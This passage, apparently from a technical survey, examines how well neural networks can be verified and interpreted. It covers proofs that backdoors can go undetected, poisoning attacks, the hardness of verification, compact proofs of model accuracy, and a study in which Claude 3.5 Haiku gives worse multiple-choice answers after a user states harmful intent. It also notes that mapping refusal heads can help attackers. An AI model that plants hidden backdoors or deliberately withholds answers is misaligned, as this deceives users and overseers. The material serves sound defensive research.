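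Other public designs have withstood similar scrutiny. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), a December 2026 news report, describes a panel of cryptographers' assessment of a new quantum attack on two widely used standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations even against their lowest security levels, and the panel found no new way for conventional computers to break the standards. Three other papers released with the attack support the security of this family of systems. HAWK was just as public, so publication can't be the reason to trust these standards more.

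A cipher also comes with a security claim precise enough to be proved wrong. HAWK's designers estimated how much work an attack would take, and others could show that the estimate was too high. The statement "We have read the weights" contains no comparable prediction about what a model will never do.

Defenders of openness can fairly answer that it makes faults easier to find. The attack on HAWK was possible because the design was public, and it came before anyone had to rely on the scheme. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders could retest the circuit for "Mary" because GPT-2's weights are public. Outsiders with the weights can also search for harmful prompts automatically instead of guessing them.

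There is a good argument for giving inspectors access to the weights, because anyone can then confirm a failure the inspectors find. But access is not evidence that anyone competent has inspected the model, and attackers can use public weights too.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

A skilled inspector with full access to a model may still be unable to find a hidden behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this for some models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it use a secret key to change any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

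Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the bank can see:

- If the bank can only query the model, the company can plant a backdoor in any model whatsoever. The bank can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. If it sees some of the altered applications, it still can't produce new ones. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
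- If the bank also has the architecture, the weights and the training data, the company can still plant an undetectable backdoor when it uses one of two simple training methods. One is called random Fourier features, and its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other trains networks with a single hidden layer of random neurons, and its proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a random network.

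In the case with full access, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Even if the company then reveals those numbers, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honest one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The theorem therefore covers every efficient interpretability method that reads the weights, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

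The theorem also limits certification. Suppose an honest training method always produces classifiers that small changes to the input can't fool, and that it can be backdoored in this way. For every input, some small change fools the altered classifier, yet it looks the same as a robust one. An efficient method that read a classifier's weights, certified the honest classifiers and never certified an altered one would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider checking the training itself. The company would have to prove that it ran the agreed method correctly and that its random numbers were genuine. This is demanding, and it doesn't help much if the bank also relies on the company to design the method.

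A client cannot rely on training the model a little more to disrupt a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can help, but only if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the inputs are.

Neither of the two training methods in the full-access result produces transformers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training method followed by obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make its workings unreadable. It also shows how to apply the technique to language models. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute and hard to reverse) and a strong form of obfuscation exist. Developers don't normally obfuscate language models, so the result doesn't show that the published weights of an ordinary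 model could contain an undetectable backdoor.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote backdoors directly into the weights of transformers. Under cryptographic assumptions, these backdoors are "unelicitable", meaning that someone without the secret can't feasibly find an input that activates one. The backdoors may still be detectable, so an inspector might notice that some weights look strange but be unable to discover what they do.

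### Whether training would produce such a backdoor

Someone built all of these models to deceive an inspector, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes this reply precise for poisoning, a common type of attack in which someone adds training examples that teach a model to misbehave whenever a prompt satisfies a hidden rule. Kaneko proves that an attacker who controls only the labels of these examples can't get the protection that cryptography gives.

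If training on the attacker's examples installs the rule, then that training procedure can learn the rule from examples. An inspector with equally many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can run the same procedure and recover the rule approximately. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with the theorem. When the hidden rule depended on one secret position in the prompt, the attack and the inspector's reconstruction improved together. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

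This is reassuring about one route, but the inspector needs examples of prompts that set off the backdoor. An auditor usually has none if the model has never misbehaved, and an attacker can make the triggers rare. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers used in training or edit the weights, as in the earlier constructions. An operator who trains a model honestly has little reason to fear an undetectable cryptographic backdoor, but someone who buys a model from an untrusted company can't rule one out by inspecting it. The theorems disprove the general claim that anyone with full access to a model could find whatever is hidden in it.

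### A network with no unexplained parts

Verification can be hard even when nobody has hidden anything. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) includes a proof step that builds a small network in which every neuron has a known purpose. The construction starts from 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them.

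The network takes one number between 0 and 1 for each variable and uses four neurons for each clause. Three neurons check the clause's three conditions, and the fourth makes sure that a clause with several true conditions counts only once. Each satisfied clause adds one third to the output. With $m$ clauses, and with $u^*$ for the smallest number of clauses that any choice leaves unsatisfied, the largest possible output is

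$$\max_x g(x) = \frac{m - u^*}{3}.$$

The output never exceeds $(m-1)/3$ exactly when no choice satisfies every clause. A fast method for checking this bound on all such networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Computer scientists believe that no such method exists, because 3-SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which would prove P = NP.

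We have this network's architecture, its weights, and a complete explanation of every part, correct for every input. We still don't know whether the network can produce the forbidden output, and finding out may require an infeasible search.

Soltanalian shows that a network can be hard to verify even if its weights aren't perfectly tuned. Even after small random changes to every weight, no exact verification method is fast on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. Soltanalian adds that this doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

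### Transformers and short proofs

Verification can be harder still for transformers, because their inputs vary in length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer encoder (a transformer that classifies texts instead of writing them) give a particular answer. The problem is undecidable for encoders that put all their attention on the highest-scoring tokens and have sufficiently expressive position encodings, meaning that no algorithm, however slow, gives the right answer for every such encoder. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) finds another undecidable problem about very simple softmax transformers without position encodings.

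Real models have a maximum input length and store each number in a fixed number of bits. Either limit makes the problem decidable, since a computer could in principle try every case that matters, but the problem is still hard. With a length limit, Sälzer and colleagues show that it is NP-complete, or harder if the permitted length can be exponentially greater than the size of the model's description. With fixed-width numbers and arbitrary position encodings, some cases provably take exponential time.

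The limits on verifying a model also apply to explanations that claim to hold on every input. For example, someone might want the smallest set of suspicious words that guarantees that a spam filter rejects a message. To confirm that explanation, we have to show that no message containing all those words gets through, which is itself a verification problem. It is also hard to check that a readable replacement computes the same function as the original model. For one idealised kind of transformer, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that the general problem of checking whether two models are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

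Feng and Stiller study leaks directly. If someone supplies a prompt that makes the model leak, we can easily check it by running the model. But certifying that no permitted prompt causes a leak is co-NP-complete, even if the model always picks the most probable token. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt, any proof system will leave some leak-free models without a short certificate that is quick to check.

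### Which assumptions still hold

Nearly all of these results rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) explains why: proving such limits outright, for general computers, is far beyond current techniques. An important assumption failed in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that solve it in

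$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, and that is enough to refute the hypothesis.

This affects a result about verifying networks. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study networks with $\ell$ layers, $d$ inputs and at most $n$ neurons. Each network divides its input space into regions and computes a simple linear function on each region. Checking every region by brute force takes about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, times a factor that depends moderately on the network's size. Froese and colleagues concluded that this method is essentially optimal, but their argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their conclusion is therefore no longer supported, though nobody has shown that it is false.

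Their other results stand. Verification is still NP-hard. If another standard assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], holds, verification for networks with two or more layers also has no algorithm with running time $f(d) \cdot N^c$, where $N$ is the size of the network's description and $c$ is a constant, so having few inputs is not enough to make a large network easy to verify. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that the new algorithms leave this assumption open. Molter also describes a proposed replacement hypothesis about finding cliques. It would probably restore the claim that brute force is optimal, because Froese and colleagues base their proof on a clique problem.

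Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is weaker and still open. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, or in $2^{n^c}$ steps for any other fixed $c < 1$. Soltanalian's network is only a constant factor larger than its formula, so if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can verify every network of size $s$ in $2^{s^{0.99}}$ steps.

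| Result | What it assumes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable backdoor in any model, for an inspector who can only query it | Secure digital signatures exist | Open; HAWK's failure doesn't matter, since one secure scheme is enough |
| Undetectable backdoor with full access, random Fourier features | Lattice problems are hard | Open |
| Undetectable backdoor with full access, one hidden layer | Finding a planted clique is hard | Open |
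| No efficient exact verifier for all networks | P ≠ NP | Open |
| A small number of inputs doesn't make verification easy | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open |
| Brute-force verification is essentially optimal | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted in October 2026 |
| Undecidability and provably exponential cases for transformers | Nothing unproved | Proved |

The attack on HAWK doesn't extend to lattice cryptography in general, and the panel that reviewed the later quantum attack found no improvement against less structured lattices. For planted cliques, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm for cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of points. Many powerful types of algorithm provably fail at that size. As with ciphers, this is evidence that the problem is hard,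 but it isn't proof.

### What the hardness results leave open

These results show that no efficient method gives the right answer for every model, but a particular model may still be easy to verify. Sälzer and colleagues note that the results also don't rule out incomplete methods, which may sometimes fail to reach an answer. Engineers already use such methods on feed-forward networks, which have no attention, and test them in an annual competition. There has been much less progress with transformers, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) finds only a few works on verifying them.

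The structure of a model can also make verification easy. Feng and Stiller consider a single attention head that decides between two outputs, one of them a leak. Suppose that the last token is fixed and that the attacker can choose every other token freely. Let $b_i > 0$ be the attention that token $i$ attracts before the weights are scaled to sum to one, $v_i$ how strongly its value favours the leak, and $\beta$ a constant. The model leaks if

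$$\beta + \frac{\sum_i b_i v_i}{\sum_i b_i} > 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \sum_i b_i\,(\beta + v_i) > 0.$$

In the second form, each token contributes a separate term. We can find the worst prompt by choosing the token with the largest term at each position. With 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this means computing 50 million terms instead of trying $50{,}000^{1000}$ prompts.

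Verification stays efficient if earlier layers only combine tokens within a short window. An idealised induction circuit qualifies if its first head can read only the current token and the one before it, and the model then chooses between two outputs. The search must then track pairs of neighbouring tokens. But if the first head can read the whole text, each token's term may depend on all the other tokens. Feng and Stiller prove that certification is then co-NP-complete in general, even with two layers of one head each.

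Real previous-token heads can usually attend to the whole text. This shortcut therefore applies to them only if a proof also shows that their combined attention to all other tokens is too small to change the answer.

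## Proofs built from an understanding of the mechanism

Feng and Stiller could certify a single attention head quickly because its structure let them consider each token separately instead of trying every prompt. Knowing what a trained model has learned can allow similar shortcuts. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of an attention head to prove how accurate a model is over every input it can receive. This is the clearest case of an explanation being used to produce a guarantee, although the model has only about 8,000 parameters.

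### A model that finds the largest number

The model takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and returns the largest. It has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. On average, the copies got 99.92 percent of all possible sequences right.

The copies all work in much the same way. The head attends from the last number in the sequence, and its QK circuit gives larger numbers higher scores, almost regardless of what the last number is. Each step up in size adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. The OV circuit copies the number the head attends to, raising that number's logit more than any other, except for numbers below about 7. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without passing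 through the head.

By the softmax formula derived earlier, the largest of the four numbers gets a weight of about 0.48 if the other three are each one smaller, and about 0.98 if they are each five smaller.

To turn this account into a proof, the researchers write a program $C$ that reads a model's weights $M$ and returns a number. They also prove a theorem that, for every model with this architecture,

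$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M).$$

The full proof consists of the theorem and a record of running the program on one model's weights, so its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that run. The explanation guides the design of the program, but the theorem doesn't assume that the explanation is true. If the explanation is wrong, the program still returns a valid lower bound on the model's performance, but the bound is low. The program assumes that the unexplained parts take the values that lower performance the most, whereas an ablation test would set them to their averages.

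### How understanding shortens the proof

The simplest proof, brute force, runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy, takes about 140 trillion operations, and requires no understanding of the model.

A second proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, uses the fact that the output is the direct path plus a weighted average of what the head copies. An average can't be more extreme than the values it averages, so to show that the model is right on 12, 50, 31, 7, it is enough to check simpler sequences with the same largest number (50), the same last number (7) and at most one other value from the original. There are about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number, with a few cases to check for each. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

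The shorter proofs also use what the head has learned. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, whatever the last number is. The program can therefore treat them as one group and assume the worst about what copying any of them would do. It then has to go through pairs of numbers instead of triples. There are 100 variants of this proof, which brings the total to 102 strategies. The main ones are:

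| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the model | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The output splits into the head's contribution and a direct path | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention grows with the size of the number | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank QK | A single direction for "size" explains nearly all of the score | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
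| Low-rank QK and direct path | The direct path is also simple | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic QK | As in low-rank QK, but without multiplying out the QK matrices | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The last three save no computation on a model this small, but the computation needed to check the parts they simplify would grow more slowly as models get larger. Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the OV circuit.

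These proofs save the most computation on longer sequences. With 20 numbers there are about $10^{36}$ possible sequences, and checking them all by brute force would take roughly $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4 percent.

Random testing gives a better estimate of average accuracy, which is about 99.5 percent for these models. But the program's figure counts only sequences on which it has proved the model right, so no attacker can find a failure among them. An attacker would search the other 11.6 percent, which contains more than $10^{35}$ sequences.

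### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues compare the strategies and conclude that shorter proofs need more understanding. They measure what a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters someone would still have to read off the model. Brute force leaves $2^{30}$, one for each of 64 logits on each input. The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$ and the shorter ones $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$. We can also learn something about the model from a short proof. Replacing the direct path with its average barely changed the guarantee, so the direct path can't depend much on the last number.

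The second conclusion is that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. The low-rank proofs treat the QK circuit as a single direction for size, which is more accurate for some of the 151 models than for others. When the researchers applied the same strategy to all of them, the models that fitted this description better tended to get higher guarantees. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit accounted for 41 percent of the variation. Across different strategies, the relationship reverses because shorter proofs discard more detail. Bounds are therefore a fair way to compare explanations only if the proofs are of similar length.

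*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used these proofs to compare rival explanations of small networks without attention, which combine two rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and proposed a third explanation.

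The proof builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of rearrangements, it compares the ideal network's lead for the right answer with the largest possible difference between the ideal and real networks' outputs. If the lead is larger, the real network must be right too. The explanation implies that the ideal network has the same lead on every pair, so running it once is enough for all 14,400 pairs.

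Of 100 trained networks, 45 got a guarantee of at least 95 percent. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. A similar proof built from one of the earlier explanations guaranteed zero percent for every network.

About half of the networks got no useful guarantee from the new explanation either. Wu and colleagues examined these and found that many did not work as the explanation says. Intervening on a network's components had been less informative, because the tests an earlier team used to support its explanation gave similar results on a network that couldn't work as that explanation says. But Wu and colleagues don't treat a failed proof as strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rely on overly pessimistic estimates.

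### Errors without structure

The guarantees in the table fall because every explanation leaves something out. In the model that finds the largest number, the score is a product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues remove the parts they understand, the remainder looks like random noise. Its actual effect is small. In the copy they studied most closely, it changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85 before the head scales them, while increasing a number by one adds about 7 to its score.

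Finding this out requires multiplying all four matrices, which is the work that a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. A proof that looks at the matrices separately has to assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way:

| How the proof bounds the leftover error | Bound | In steps of size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out only part of the product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
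| Bound the matrices one after another | 97 | 14 |
| Use only the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, the proof can't rule out that a number 13 below the largest gets more attention than the largest. Only about 40 percent of sequences have a gap of more than 13 between their largest number and the next smaller one. Switching from the second method to the third lowered this copy's guaranteed accuracy from 63.5 to 29.3 percent. The last bound is far larger than the range of scores, so it would guarantee essentially nothing.

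MLPs have the same problem. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Its attention is fixed, so the MLP does the interesting work. They found that each of its 512 neurons acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

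Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer, $k$ is a frequency the model has learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

The proof uses calculus to limit how far the rectangles can be from the true area, so it doesn't have to try every pair of inputs. The resulting upper bound on the relative error is 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the real error is 0.03 to 0.05. A bound below 1 is informative about the MLP, but this one is at least ten times too large. Yip and colleagues explain that gaps and overlaps between rectangles partly cancel, and that they don't know how to calculate this effect efficiently.

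In a deep model, the errors also pass from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for building a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on many layers at once. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound on the error after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l ,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the dictionary introduces there. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the bound after 40 layers would be about ten billion. The actual errors might mostly cancel, but the proof can't take credit for that without a reason why they do.

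The researchers tried the recipe on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. They got a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. One cause is that several features usually act on a neuron together, while the proof treats the strongest one as if it acted alone. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 percent of the total effect. Training the dictionary to reduce this overlap raised that share to 80 percent but made the reconstructions about 20 percent worse.

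Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors do not build up. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) list fine-tuning, heuristic arguments and sampling as possible remedies. Fine-tuning might remove the noise, but the proof would then apply only to the altered model. The other two estimate how errors typically combine. That may be enough for a claim about average accuracy, but an attacker can look for an input on which the errors combine badly.

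### Bounds that need no explanation

Most methods for verifying neural networks use only the architecture and the weights. The simplest, interval bound propagation, gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit and passes these limits through each operation. It does not track how the numbers are related, so if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, it gives $x - x$ limits of −2 and 2, although $x - x$ is always zero. Linear relaxation keeps more of these relationships by using linear functions as limits. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) develops this approach and describes the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage".

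In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep still more structure, including the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose the first of three weights lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3, and the first leads it by at least 0.2.

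They use this to certify that a head keeps attending most to the same token when every entry of the input vectors changes by up to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, their method certifies 70.2 percent of cases in the first layer of GPT-2 small, compared with 52.3 percent for interval bounds. An automated search found counterexamples in 27.3 percent of cases, so no method could certify more than 72.7 percent. In the second layer, their method certifies 47.9 percent and the search found no counterexample in 78.1 percent, which leaves about 30 percent of cases unresolved. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, their method certifies 41.1 percent with $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, and the search found no counterexample in 90.9 percent. Each input takes about 45 minutes for that model.

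Zhang and colleagues also tested two heads that Wang and colleagues had classed as duplicate-token heads in the circuit for "Mary". With $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, they could certify the first head on all 60 test sentences and the second on only one, though the second had found the duplicate in only 36 of the sentences to begin with. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, they could certify neither.

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token, so such a certificate doesn't cover replacing even one word. Someone who attacks a model by typing can only replace whole tokens. On BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, Zhang and colleagues did analyse sets that contain five paraphrases of a sentence. They could certify the most-attended token in 43 to 57 percent of cases for one head and in 0 to 57 percent for the other.

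They can also certify outputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, GPT-2 small's predicted token stayed ahead of the 19 tokens ranked just below it on 45 of 50 prompts, but they could show that it beat every other token in the vocabulary on only 20. These results, and those for deeper layers, rely on an error term that they estimated from samples and then enlarged as a precaution. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but such an estimate is weaker than a proof. Their results for attention in the first layer don't need this estimate.

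| Work | Model | What the bound covers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One attention head, about 8,000 parameters | Share of correct answers | Every sequence of 4, 5, 10 or 20 numbers |
| Wu and colleagues | One hidden layer, no attention | Share of correct answers | All 14,400 pairs |
| Yip and colleagues | One MLP with 512 neurons | Error in the MLP's calculation | All 3,481 pairs |
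| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2, up to 355 million parameters | Whether the most-attended or predicted token changes | Tiny changes to the vectors of a given text |

The proofs based on explanations cover every input to a toy model, while the general methods work on real language models but cover almost no text beyond the test inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) looks for a compromise by designing models whose circuits are easier to check. A solver checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple program on every input in a stated domain. The paper doesn't aim to verify whole language models. If a circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a symbolic stand-in, and the result is a proof about the stand-in.

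### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove much broader claims. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states the requirements the system must meet, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets them, provided the world model is right. This guarantee can be a probability bound instead of a full proof.

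One line is enough to specify the claim that a model never writes a certain password, and the world model hardly matters because the text itself shows whether the password was written. Proving that a system never helps anyone cause serious harm requires a specification that defines harm and a world model that predicts what people do with the system's answers.

Critics concentrate on claims of the second kind. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the programme hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into working out the threats directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson compares the programme to the models structural engineers use for bridges and buildings,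 and points out that its supporters hope for far stronger guarantees than those models give.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this in their definition. The world model doesn't have to be complete, and its level of detail can depend on the specification. Where possible, it should allow for more outcomes than can happen, so that its mistakes are on the safe side. A system could also watch for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a safe mode. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one of their co-authors called formal verification "critically important for AI safety" and compared the criticism to an old dispute over whether to prove programs correct. The co-author thinks the scepticism in that dispute has had disastrous consequences over the past 45 years.

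Developers who train a world model on data also have to establish how reliable it is. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews research on learned world models that agents use for planning, and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a model is safe. Errors in what an agent observes or remembers can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic. It points to methods that measure how far a learned model departs from the real environment, and proposes that agents, as they learn, build a model that software can verify. The measurements would presumably hold only in situations like those in which they were made.

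The critics' objection is strong when a claim depends on predicting how people and institutions behave, but it matters much less for narrow claims about a model's output. The main difficulty in proving those narrow claims is that the verifier has to handle the unstructured errors inside the model.

### What AI provers change

*Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the main bottleneck in scaling compact proofs. In 2026, AI-written proofs that a computer checks step by step reached millions of lines, which removes much of this labour. An AI prover could presumably write compact proofs for thousands of circuits. Nobody would have to read them, as long as people trusted the checker, understood the theorem and confirmed that it applied to the weights in use.

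An AI prover might also find tighter bounds. In the sub-cubic proof, Gross and colleagues raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent, with about the same amount of computation, by handling sums more carefully. If two terms depend on the same number, taking the worst case of each separately can give that number two different values, which loosens the bound. They avoided most of this looseness by separating out the average of one term. An AI prover could search for many more such improvements, and might find out how the errors in Yip and colleagues' rectangles cancel.

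The crosscoder recipe can already be applied to any model with a suitable dictionary, but it still gives an empty bound for a whole language model, so labour is not the only obstacle. If errors cancel for a reason that has a short description, a prover may find it. If they cancel only as random numbers tend to, a proof has to calculate their combined effect in full or allow for the worst case. The full calculation is feasible for four small matrices, but for a language model it could take almost as much computation as trying every input. The hardness results make it unlikely that any prover has a fast method that works for all models.

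People also have to decide what to prove. A correct proof that the exact password never appears in a reply would not rule out the model giving the password away in pieces, which the filter described earlier also failed to prevent.

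## Attention heads in refusals and in prompt injection

Compact proofs so far cover small tasks such as finding the largest of four numbers. People who run language models have other concerns, such as whether a model will refuse to help someone who plans to do harm, and whether text from a third party can make it act against its user. Researchers can partly explain what attention heads do in both cases.

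### A model that withholds the right answer

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, studied what happens when a user states a harmful purpose before asking a multiple-choice question. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each. The model answered all of them correctly without the harmful statement, but only 62 (48.1 percent) with it. That is about what guessing would give, whereas a model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero, so the statement seems to disrupt the model's choice more than it reverses it.

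The researchers considered three explanations, and their evidence left one, that something interferes with the attention of the answer-selection heads, which carry the chosen letter to the output. The "correct answer" feature was weaker than before but still more active on the right option in about 93 percent of cases, which is evidence against the explanation that the model comes to represent the wrong answer as correct. The answer-selection heads also no longer attended reliably to the right option, so the problem arises before a later component could switch the letter.

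Goel and colleagues looked for the interference with QK attribution, which lists the feature pairs behind an attention score. The usual pair, the "correct answer" feature in the key and a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer in the query, still raises the score of the right option after the harmful statement. But a second pair, with features for harmful phrases in the key and a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" in the query, now lowers that score. The "refuse and redirect" feature is active on ordinary text where the model detects a harmful request and offers something else. In a typical answer-selection head, the second pair's interaction is 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The "refuse and redirect" feature hardly interacts with the "correct answer" feature.

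Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right option normally scores 4 and the wrong one 1. The right option then gets 95 percent of the attention the two share. If the harm features subtract 3.5 from the right option's score and only 0.3 from the wrong one's, the scores become 0.5 and 0.7, and the right option's share drops to 45 percent. The model still marks the right answer as correct, but the head now attends slightly more to the wrong one.

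When the researchers suppressed the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93 percent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention. Tests on the keys gave less clear results. Turning down a harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore the correct answer, while turning it up on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81 percent. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm with several features spread over many layers. They also found that the dictionary's error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways they haven't worked out.

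This explains fairly well why the model gets these questions wrong, but it explains much less about refusals in general. When a model answers in free text, there are no option letters to attend to. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when users list symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, or ask for a fake invoice, but they leave a proper study of those cases to later work. They examined only one model. Its base version, which has not had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, still scores 100 percent after the harmful statement. They don't know whether that training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. They also didn't search for statements of purpose that the harm features would miss.

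The model gave the right answer to someone who had stated a harmful purpose on 62 of the 129 questions. On most of the other 67, it gave an answer that it internally represented as wrong. An operator might want a guarantee against either behavior. The mechanism helps to explain both, but it doesn't limit how often either will occur on other questions.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) is among the papers that find refusal can depend on only a few heads. Knowing the mechanism can therefore help attackers as well as defenders. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), by contrast, identifies a small fraction of heads that make refusal less likely in models that reason at length before answering.

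Even a full list of such heads would probably leave out most of what makes a model refuse. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from models trained to refuse harmful requests into their counterparts without that training. Copying the MLP weights carried over at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention weights, on every benchmark of harmful requests and in both pairs of models. This fits the Claude study, where attention heads use a signal about harm that other parts of the network may have helped to compute. Copying more layers from the refusing model sometimes made refusals less common, so the effects of the copied parts didn't simply add up.

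### Why the architecture does not separate instructions from data

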